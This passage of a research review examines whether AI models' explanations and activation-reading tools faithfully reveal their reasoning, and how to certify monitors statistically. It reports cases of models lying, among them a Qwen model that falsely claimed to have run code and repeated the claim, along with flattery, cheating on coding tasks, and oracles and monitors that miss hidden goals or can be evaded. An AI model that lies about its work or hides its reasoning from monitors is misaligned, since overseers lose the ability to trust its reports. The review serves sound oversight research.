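| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained to explain itself | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from the text alone | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

On the disputes, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that saw only the question and Qwen's answer, attributed every answer to the user's opinion. It therefore never missed a real influence, but its explanations didn't show which answers the opinion had changed. The ordinary Qwen model's explanations tended to leave out the opinion even when it had mattered. On the exam questions they were much more informative, though they still omitted the hint in most cases where it had mattered. These results are for explanations given after the answer, with Qwen's reasoning mode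 off, so they don't measure its chain of thought.

Hint experiments also become harder to run as models improve, because if hints rarely sway a model, there are few cases in which to check its explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) call this a vanishing signal in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem when their large Qwen model so rarely gave consistently wrong answers to exam questions that they had to let some hints point to the right answer.

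### Whether the explanation draws on the real cause

A model that doesn't mention the hint may still have used it to write the explanation, or it may have worked only from the answer. The text looks the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the difference in the activations.

One test patched activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the scale used. Activations from a run with a different hint shifted them by 0.189. Nearly all the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of its hint, so the shift is little evidence that the explanation draws on the original decision.

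The main test worked like amnesic probing. It erased the direction in the activations that identifies the hint and compared the result with a control:

$$\text{specificity}=\Delta(I_C)-\Delta(I_0)$$

$\Delta$ is the resulting shift in the next-word probabilities, as a fraction of the shift caused by changing the hint itself. $I_C$ erases the hint direction. $I_0$ erases a direction fitted by the same procedure, but with the labels for each question's hint scrambled.

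In Llama-3.2-3B, the directions explained about 95% of the variation between hints on new questions. Erasing them produced a shift of 0.28%, which was clearly above zero and larger than the shift from random directions with the same typical geometry. But the scrambled directions reproduced 61–76% of that shift, so at most about 0.1% was specific to the hint. Eftekharizadeh had required in advance that this control reproduce clearly less than half of the shift, and none of the three main models met that standard. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met it on one test, but the edits along the hint direction were about three times as large as those in one control and twelve times as large as those in the other, which could explain the difference.

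A failure under this standard means only that the link is "not established". The hint could influence the explanation through parts of the network that the test didn't touch. The design also can't separate which option the hint names from whether the hint agrees with the answer, because changing the hint changes both. So a developer can't cite these results to show that after-the-fact explanations are pure invention. A direction that accurately predicts a model's real reasons also isn't enough to show that the model reports them.

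### What a monitor can still find in the text

A monitor, usually another model, reads a model's output for signs of misbehaviour. It can succeed even if the text omits some causes of the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs. The stated reason was at best incomplete, because it left out the effect of list position, but that omission would not hinder a monitor looking for password theft, for example.

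A model can easily leave out a brief influence, such as a position in a list or an expert's opinion, because it can use the influence without writing anything down. A harmful plan with many steps is probably harder to carry out without writing some of it down. The omission rate in a hint experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often a monitor will miss misbehaviour.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports monitoring results on five evaluations of misconduct such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. An external model that read only the transcripts, without any chain of thought, achieved an average AUROC of 0.828. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one transcript, Qwen3.6-27B claimed to have run code that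 it had not run, and repeated the claim when asked. Its own explanation did not reveal the lie, but checking whether any code had run would have exposed it.

This is evidence only that text can be useful. The paper also cites 2026 OpenAI work suggesting that chains of thought get harder to monitor as models become more capable. A safety case needs the monitor's own hit rate and false alarm rate on the misbehaviour in question.

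### Predicting behaviour on changed inputs

Hint experiments check one known cause. Counterfactual simulatability is a broader test, which measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. For example, if a model says it diagnosed heart disease mainly because of a patient's age, the observer should expect a different answer for a similar but much younger patient.

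Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit against what the observer could predict without the explanation:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

$A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.3. A negative gain means that the explanations mislead the observer.

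The study tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on yes-or-no questions about patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas. Each changed input was a real case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids unnatural inputs, which are a problem in many tests of heat maps. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers on 7,000 pairs of cases.

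The explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. Chains of thought led to the same conclusion as explanations written for users. The benefit varied by topic, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve and kill the men. An average gain is therefore weak evidence that any one explanation is true.

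An explanation can produce a real gain without reporting the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But the replacements kept between 88% and 95% of the original gain, so most of the benefit was available from another model's account of why one might give that answer.

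### Activation-reading tools against the transcript alone

Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar test to tools that read activations, using behaviour they had not planted. Their procedure starts with tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigating model picks out surprising responses, edits the prompts to find the cause, and runs each edited prompt 30 times.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 responses. The code had two parameters called "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b", which doesn't change what the code does, reduced the errors to 1 of 30 responses, so the names had apparently caused most of the errors.

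The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed it by at most 15. A predictor model then estimated the probability of each claim. In the transcript-only baseline it saw just the conversation and the claim. In the other conditions it could also question an activation oracle, or get descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, up to five times. These are the AUROC scores for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

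| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool beat the baseline with any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. Changing the number of queries or the amount of output made no difference, and the result was the same for Qwen3-8B. Without the baseline, a developer could have reported that an activation oracle predicts behaviour with an AUROC of 0.81, which sounds good but would be no evidence for the oracle.

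The tools' output did influence the predictions. Gemma once looked up the channel "xqc" on Twitch, a video streaming site, although the user had not named a channel. It had copied a default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder described the activations in terms of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Such descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated the causal link in only 3 of the 479 cases where the feature caused the behaviour.

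### Why the two studies differ

Mayne and colleagues evaluated models' own explanations, while Karvonen and colleagues mainly evaluated tools that read activations. Their results conflict on whether models' own explanations help observers. Karvonen and colleagues gave observers the explanations that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B wrote of their own surprising behaviour, and found no benefit. After training on the results of earlier investigations, the models wrote explanations that helped weak observers but misled strong ones with specific predictions that were often wrong.

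The most likely reason is the choice of cases. A decision about heart disease depends on a few listed features, and one sentence is enough to list those that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour, often in long conversations where it had several plausible causes. Their strongest observers could also predict a good deal from the transcript alone, which left less for an explanation to add. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that they did not use the best observers available.

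Neither study tests the cases that matter most to a safety argument. Mayne and colleagues tested mainly tabular data and yes-or-no answers, where the models had no obvious reason to mislead, and their measure is an average. Karvonen and colleagues tested only causes that can be found by changing the prompt. Anyone with access to the model could do that without the tools, so the tools would be most valuable for other questions, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected an answer. They argue that failure on checkable cases is a bad sign for uncheckable ones, which is reasonable but not conclusive. They also excluded methods that intervene on the model, because intervening comes close to running the experiment whose result is supposed to be predicted.

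Karvonen and colleagues also doubt that the tools are useful for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a puzzling behaviour and described only the behaviour to two older Claude models. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are few, but a developer who credits a tool with a discovery could easily run the same check.

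### Reading the activations or guessing from context

An activation oracle can give a correct answer without finding anything in the activations beyond the text that produced them. It reconstructs that text from the activations and then answers as any reader of the text would, which Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. If the activations come from a conversation about a tax return, an oracle asked what the model is thinking about can say "tax deductions" and be right. But a safety case would use an oracle to find out what the text doesn't show.

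The transcript-only baseline is the most direct control. A reader that has the text but not the activations answers the same questions as the oracle, and only the oracle's advantage over that reader counts as evidence. The baseline should be a strong model, because a weak one would make the oracle look better than it is.

Another control is to choose questions that can't be answered from the text. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split another model's chain of thought in two. It wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from the first part only. Training on such questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where a score of 0 means chance performance. A good guesser can still anticipate how an argument will continue, so this control reduces the confound but doesn't eliminate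 it.

A cleaner test is to plant a secret in the model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep a word such as "leaf" or "moon" secret while giving clues to it. They then had the models write uninformative text, so that the text itself revealed little about the secret. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model still recovered most of the secrets of the models trained to give clues, so it must have used information in the activations. Developers can also ask the oracle the same question about activations from a model with a different secret. If the answer stays the same, the oracle is not reading the secret from the activations.

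A secret word is easier to spot than an ordinary cause because it appears nowhere in the prompt, so an investigator can look for concepts that don't belong. In the cases Karvonen and colleagues studied, the cause was usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, and the hard part was telling which of many such parts had mattered.

Oracles also give made-up answers. Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that most attempts agree on. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least 8 of 10 attempts had to agree, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer. Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is right, because an oracle with a consistent bias will repeat the same mistake. Oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. On one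 test for flattery, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were no better than chance, yet the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well, with an AUROC of 0.83. A developer who asked such an oracle whether a model was flattering the user and accepted its "No" would be falsely reassured.

### A blind spot acquired in training

It would seem sensible to train an oracle on the very model it is meant to examine. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this by training one oracle on each of their secret-keeping models. For the models trained to give clues, without any ordinary conversations mixed into their training, the results were the opposite of what one would expect:

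| The oracle's training activations came from | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|
| the original model, with no secret | 94% |
| a model with a different secret | 71% |
| a model with the same secret | 35% |

The word was clearly available, since the first oracle recovered it. A probe could also identify it from the internal activations of the oracles that failed to name it. Removing the weights that training had added to certain middle layers of these oracles raised the probability of the right word again. The failure was also specific to the word. Given a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" and name "moon", and the oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse.

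A plausible reason is that the secret was present in the activations throughout training but rarely helped with the training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Similarly, if a developer trained an oracle on a model that already had a persistent hidden goal, the oracle might learn to ignore that goal while still reporting other information.

The evidence comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and five secret words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret. Even so, developers can adopt two simple checks now. They can compare the oracle with one trained on an earlier version of the model, and they can plant a secret in the model before training the oracle to see whether the oracle learns to overlook it.

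### What a safety argument may claim

If a model has no reason to mislead, its written explanations can support claims about how useful they are on average. For example, a developer might claim that, for loan applications like those tested, the model's explanations of its decisions reduced an observer's errors in predicting its decisions on similar applications by 30%. The claim should identify the observer, report the share of explanations that misled it, and compare the model's own explanations with those of another model. Such a claim doesn't show whether a particular explanation is true. Changing the feature that the explanation cites and rerunning the model gives better evidence of that.

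The claim that a model has no reason to mislead needs support. Developers often train models to please users or pass tests, and either goal can reward a misleading explanation without anyone intending it. Mayne and colleagues explicitly leave open how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness when a model has something to hide.

The evaluations in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* come closer to that second situation, because the model's training gave it incentives that conflicted with honesty. The researchers compared several ways of detecting the misconduct:

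| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ask the model directly | 0.776 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| External model reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Ask the model after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Ask an "observer" trained within the same model | 0.907 |

The observer shares the model's weights but has a separate role, with its own place in the conversation. The researchers trained it on questions about the model's behaviour whose answers they could check, and rewarded it only for accuracy. A version with the same kind of training but no separate role scored 0.877.

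Two larger models with the same training data but different weights scored only 0.684 and 0.647 as observers. The researchers take this as evidence that an observer benefits from access to the model's computation. The gap probably overstates that benefit, since both models also did worse than the external model that just read the transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage from such access when they trained two models of similar size to predict their own and each other's behaviour.

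These averages support the claim that the observer detects certain kinds of misconduct in Qwen3.6-27B better than the alternatives, but not that it would reveal whatever the model is hiding. The observer's training can reward accuracy only on behaviour that researchers have sampled and checked, which excludes anything the model does only in circumstances they never created. The test of cheating on programming tasks also had just 40 examples.

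When a model may have a reason to mislead, text that reveals misconduct deserves much more weight than text that looks innocent. An admission gives investigators something to check, though it can also be wrong. A Qwen model trained to explain itself attributed about 30% of answers to hints that had made no difference. An innocent explanation is evidence of safety only to the extent that the same method has exposed misconduct in models with a similar reason to hide it.

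## How much faithfulness is enough, and how to show it has been reached

How faithful an explanation must be depends on the decision it supports. A fidelity score of 0.95 may be more than an engineer needs to look for a bug but far too low to protect a patient. Developers have to work out the level they need for their own use, preferably before they measure anything, and then run enough tests to show that they have reached it.

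### Working back from the decision

An explanation can raise a false alarm by showing a fault that the model doesn't have, or give false reassurance by showing nothing wrong when the model is behaving dangerously. How serious each error is depends on what people do with the explanation.

Some explanations only suggest a hypothesis. For example, an engineer sees a bright spot in the corner of a heat map, suspects that the pneumonia model relies on the ward's mark, and checks by adding the mark to other scans. A false alarm wastes an afternoon, but the experiment settles the question regardless of the heat map. A method that is right one time in five can be well worth using this way, as long as nobody treats the absence of a bright spot as evidence that the model doesn't rely on the mark.

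A hospital might also use explanations for triage, to choose which scans a radiologist should read twice. False alarms would take up the radiologist's time, so the method must pick out problem scans much better than chance. A scan it misses still gets its ordinary reading.

Clearing a system for release reverses the priorities. A false alarm delays the release, but false reassurance puts a faulty model in front of patients, and there may be no later check to catch the fault. In this case developers can calculate the detection rate they need:

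$$H=N(1-d)\,u$$

$N$ is the number of dangerous errors the model makes in a year, $d$ is the share that the explanation exposes, and $u$ is the share of the remaining errors that the other safeguards also miss. $H$ is the number of errors that reach patients.

Suppose the model wrongly clears 200 patients a year, radiologists catch half of the errors that the explanations miss, and the hospital will accept at most 5 undetected errors. Then $200(1-d)\times0.5$ can be no more than 5, so $d$ must be at least 95%. Without the radiologists, it must be at least 97.5%. The 95% figure is safe only if radiologists catch half of the errors that the explanations miss, rather than half of all errors. If both miss the same faint signs of disease, $u$ is close to 1 and the hospital needs 97.5%. The limit of 5 is a judgement about acceptable harm, which the hospital has to defend on other grounds.

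### Averages and rare dangers

An average fidelity of 99.99% can hide a failure on the one case in 10,000 that is dangerous, just as a sparse autoencoder's score can hide its failure on a rare word. More tests of the same kind would only measure the average more precisely. Developers therefore need to score the dangerous cases separately and account for how rare they are.

A hypothetical monitor examines a language model's activations in a million sessions, 100 of which are dangerous. It detects 95% of the dangerous sessions and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others.

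| Sessions | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts (0.9%) are true. The monitor classifies 99.0% of all sessions correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alert would classify 99.99% correctly.

Whether this monitor is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If a person reviews each flagged session, they will check about 105 harmless sessions for every dangerous one they find, which may be worthwhile if the danger is a serious cyberattack. If the alert closes the user's account, the monitor locks out 9,999 innocent users to stop 95 dangerous sessions. For half of the alerts to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%.

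A second monitor with the same error rates could check every alert from the first. If the two monitors made their mistakes independently, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, but monitors that use the same activations probably don't make independent mistakes.

A session without an alert has about a 1 in 198,000 chance of being dangerous, compared with 1 in 10,000 for an unchecked session. The first figure assumes that the monitor misses dangerous sessions at the same rate as in testing, but an attacker who discovers one kind of session that the monitor misses can repeat it and raise that rate.

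### How many tests a claim needs

If an explanation fails with probability $p$ in each independent test, the probability of no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. So 300 tests without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 such tests. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

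The tests have to be independent and resemble the cases the claim covers. Three hundred sentences from one template may amount to little more than one test if the explanation succeeds or fails on the whole template. Rare dangers cause a bigger problem, because a random sample of 30,000 of the monitor's sessions would contain only about three dangerous ones. If the monitor caught all three, its true detection rate could still be as low as 37%. To support a claim of at least 95% detection, the developers would need the monitor to catch all of 59 independent dangerous sessions, most of which they would probably have to stage. They would also need a reason to believe that staged sessions are as hard to detect as real ones.

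Many fidelity scores are not simply pass or fail. For any score between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent tests, $\hat\theta_n$, is likely to be from the true average $\theta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\theta_n-\theta|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

To get a margin of $\varepsilon$, testers therefore need $n\ge\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ tests. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is $3.69/0.0002$, or about 18,400 tests. That is far more than the 300 clean tests that limit a failure rate to 1%, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for scores that vary as much as possible, while a run of clean tests is evidence that the scores hardly vary.

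### Checking the results while the tests run

These formulas assume that the testers fix $n$ in advance. But testers often look at the results after, say, 100 tests, run some more, and stop when the score looks good. Each extra look makes it more likely that they will stop on a score that is good by chance, so the true confidence falls below 95%.

Asiaee designed Certified Interventional Fidelity for this situation. The testers first declare which inputs they will sample, which interventions they will make, and how they will score each result between 0 and 1. The method then replaces the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true average, however often the testers check the results. The method doesn't produce explanations.

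The simplest version spreads the 5% risk of error over every possible look at the results. The first look gets 3.04%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. With this method, a margin of 0.01 would take about 139,000 tests instead of 18,400.

A second version takes advantage of scores that vary little. It imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the true average is $m$. After $n$ tests the gambler has

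$$K_n(m)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)\big)$$

where $Y_t$ is the score in test $t$ and $\lambda_t$ is the bet, which the gambler chooses before seeing that score. If the true average is $m$, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The testers can therefore rule out any $m$ against which the gambler does reach 20.

For example, suppose an explanation passes every test and the gambler always places the largest allowed bet, ½, against $m=0.9$. Each test multiplies the money by $1+0.5\times0.1=1.05$, so it reaches 20 after 62 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, it took 64 tests to show that a perfect explanation had a fidelity of at least 0.90, slightly more than 62 because the bets start at zero and take a few tests to reach the maximum. The simpler version needed 889 tests.

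He applied both versions to GPT-2 small, using the task of completing sentences about Mary and John. In each test he scored a circuit by its recovery under activation patching. The table gives the average recovery and the number of tests the betting version needed to certify two levels.

| Attention heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Tests to certify 0.90 | Tests to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
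| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The simpler version could not certify 0.95 for any of the circuits within 2,000 tests. Using fewer tests matters because each one requires running the model again.

All five circuits reached both levels, so the certificates give no reason to prefer one as the explanation. Asiaee says explicitly that his method makes the estimate of a score reliable but can't show that the score captures the model's causal structure. The method also doesn't rule out rare failures, because it certifies only an average.

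The certificate also applies only to the declared interventions. Asiaee simplified a classifier of handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. The simplified network agreed with the original in 99.0% of tests when he swapped each of the remaining neurons with probability 0.1, but in only 68.9% when the probability was 0.5. At 0.1, the betting version needed only 64 tests to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90, which the simplified network did not reach at 0.5.

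### Targeted searches and selected winners

Testers who find a failure have good reason to look for more like it, but concentrating the search on failures makes the explanation look worse than it is. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the tests. Suppose 1% of the declared interventions cause failures, and testers draw half of their interventions from the declared distribution and half from only those that cause failures. About 505 of 1,000 tests then fail. Failures are 50.5 times as common in the tests as in the declared distribution, so each counts as $1/50.5$ of a test. The weighted total is 10 failures per 1,000 tests, which is the correct rate of 1%.

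The correction keeps the estimate valid, but the search was not very effective in his experiments. A sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests to show that a poor explanation had a fidelity below 0.70, compared with 88 for random sampling. To certify a good explanation, it needed 3,800 tests, compared with 1,217 for random sampling. The poor explanation failed in about 45% of tests, so there was little need to search for failures. The method might do better when failures are rare, but it searches only over interventions and still draws the inputs at random, so it would not help find the 100 dangerous sessions in a million.

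Selection, by contrast, makes explanations look better than they are. If a team tests 20 explanations and computes a separate 95% interval for each, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value can be as high as 64%. The explanation with the highest score is also more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% risk by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, this raises the Hoeffding requirement for a margin of 0.01 from about 18,400 to 41,500 tests per candidate. The team can instead choose a winner on one set of data and test only that winner on another.

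### Guarantees that cover every input

Sampling can't rule out a failure that is rarer than the sample can detect. For some models, developers can instead calculate the worst case. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define the maximum deviation between a model $f$ and a reference model $f_0$ that people already consider safe:

$$\max_{x\in\mathcal{C}}D\big(f(x),f_0(x)\big)$$

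$D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and the certification set $\mathcal{C}$ is meant to contain every input the model might receive, however unlikely. A bank could compare a new lending model with a scoring system it has used for years.

The maximum is easy to calculate if both models are decision trees. A tree gives the same output to every applicant in the same leaf, so the bank only has to compare overlapping leaves. With 20 leaves in one tree and 30 in the other, at most 600 comparisons cover every possible applicant. The maximum is also easy to calculate for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. For large collections of trees, Wei and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds on the maximum.

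They used the method to find combinations of features to examine more closely. In a mortgage example, the reference tree gave applicants with debts above 52% of their income a low probability of approval. The new model's predictions differed most from the tree's for such applicants who had also requested preapproval, which the new model weighted heavily in their favour. In another example, the new model made sensible distinctions that the reference tree did not make. A large deviation is therefore a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the new model is unsafe.

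Wei and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, but they show how a readable approximation $\hat f$ could help:

$$\max_{\mathcal{C}}D(f,f_0)\le\max_{\mathcal{C}}D(f,\hat f)+\max_{\mathcal{C}}D(\hat f,f_0)$$

This holds if $D$ behaves like a distance. For example, if the approximation never differs from the network by more than 0.05 or from the reference by more than 0.10, the network never differs from the reference by more than 0.15. The 0.05 is a limit on the explanation's worst-case error, but most methods report only the average error. Wei and colleagues knew of no post-hoc method that guarantees such a limit, and they warn that finding the limit may be as hard as comparing the network with the reference directly.

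Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used verification software to prove that circuits in small image networks stayed within a set tolerance of the full network's output for every image in a small region around the test images. To do this, they joined each network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input. Circuits checked only on sampled images met this standard in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the search required this proof at every step, all the circuits met the standard and were only slightly larger.

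The searches averaged 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second without proofs, even though the networks were tiny by current standards. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models. Their guarantee also covers only small changes to known images, so it probably wouldn't cover an X-ray from an unfamiliar scanner.

### Compact proofs

Developers can also use an explanation of a model to prove a guarantee about its accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They could find a model's exact accuracy by running it on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They hoped a good explanation would let them prove a lower bound close to that accuracy with far less computation.

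The explanation was that the model's single attention head attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. The shorter proofs kept the parts of the computation that this explanation covers and assumed that everything else took the values that would reduce accuracy most. If the explanation leaves out little, the guaranteed accuracy stays high. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

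| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the model's parts and check a smaller set of inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The accuracy that a proof guarantees depends on more than the explanation's faithfulness. The last two proofs use the same explanation of the same models, but a cruder algebraic step in one of them halves the guarantee. Among proofs of the same type, however, Gross and colleagues found higher guarantees for models whose attention matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this approach as a way to grade explanations from any other method on both accuracy and simplicity.

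These guarantees are also averages. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so it would not help against a danger that occurs on one input in 10,000.

Extending the proofs to larger models is difficult because small unexplained errors add up. If each of 20 layers can add an error of up to one unit, a proof has to allow for a total of 20, although independent random errors of that size would typically total between 4 and 5. Proving a tighter bound requires showing that the errors don't all go in the same direction, and there may be no short way to show this. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with their one-layer models. When they approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suggest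 that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case, which would give up some of the certainty of a proof.

### Whether a second analyst would get the same explanation

The statistics so far apply to a fixed explanation, but a method for discovering circuits can return a different circuit on each run. Researchers usually measure how much two circuits agree by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

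Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, trace some of the variation to the models themselves. Even when they calculated a component's effect exactly, it varied widely between inputs of the same kind, so its average depends on which inputs are in the dataset. Faster approximate methods add more error. The cut-off that decides which connections to include can then turn a small difference in scores into a different circuit. They recommend redrawing the dataset many times (they did so 100 times) and reporting how much the circuit changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a method that gives more stable circuits than a standard one when researchers redraw the data, at comparable faithfulness.

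Low overlap between circuits undermines only some claims. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits for flattery from two random draws of examples had an overlap of only 0.58. Yet the activation changes derived from these circuits pointed in nearly the same direction (0.97, where 1 is identical) and reduced flattery by similar amounts. The instability would matter a great deal if a developer claimed that these particular connections cause flattery, but hardly at all if the claim were only that the intervention reduces it.

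High overlap doesn't prove faithfulness either. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 random seeds for 100 image classes. Its method is stable by design because it leaves out components when the evidence for them is borderline. The result shows that the method's findings are repeatable, but developers would still have to test whether they are correct.

Random seeds may be a minor problem compared with the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) searched for the circuit behind the same task in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of published settings, including the search method, the type of ablation and the score. Of these combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

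Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of combinations, placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common, given by 28.5%, placed it in the late layers. Using the same seed reduced the disagreement by less than 0.1 percentage points, while using the same score reduced it to 59.4%. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored the part of each statement about size, 27.1% of pairs still gave different layers.

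This is a preprint about one model and one task, and some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because different types of ablation test different claims. The sample is also uneven, with one of the four scores accounting for 52% of the circuits because the others often yielded none that met the required threshold. Still, a developer who reports one circuit from one combination of settings gives a reviewer no way to know whether other reasonable settings would have contradicted it.

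Mahale proposes the rule that a statement is fit to submit to a regulator only if at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the defensible settings produce it. Even with a lenient $\alpha$ of 20%, the most common statement falls far short of the required 80%. However, a developer could pass by reporting only huge circuits that explain very little. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections gave the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size, because a circuit that large touches nearly every part of the model. The rule therefore needs a comparison with random circuits and a separate test of faithfulness. *CIRCUS* (2026) instead records how often each connection appears across settings, which separates a stable core from the connections that depend on the analyst's choices.

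### What the EU AI Act asks for

Mahale designed his rule for the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to submit technical documentation. According to the amended 2026 text he quotes, the documentation must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms and assess the technical measures that help people interpret its outputs. People affected by certain automated decisions also have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

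None of these provisions sets a minimum fidelity score, a confidence level or a tolerance for disagreement between analysts. The thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95% that Mahale tests are his own proposals. "Clear and meaningful" describes how well a person can understand and use an explanation, not whether it is faithful. By contrast, the American rules on credit refusals expressly require the stated reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

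A provider that reports a fidelity of 0.95 therefore has to justify the figure by what the decision requires, because these provisions give no number it can cite. The hospital did this when it calculated that it needed a detection rate of 95%. A regulator can then question each part of the calculation, such as the assumption that radiologists catch half of the remaining errors.

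## Whether the explanation improves the decision it is meant for

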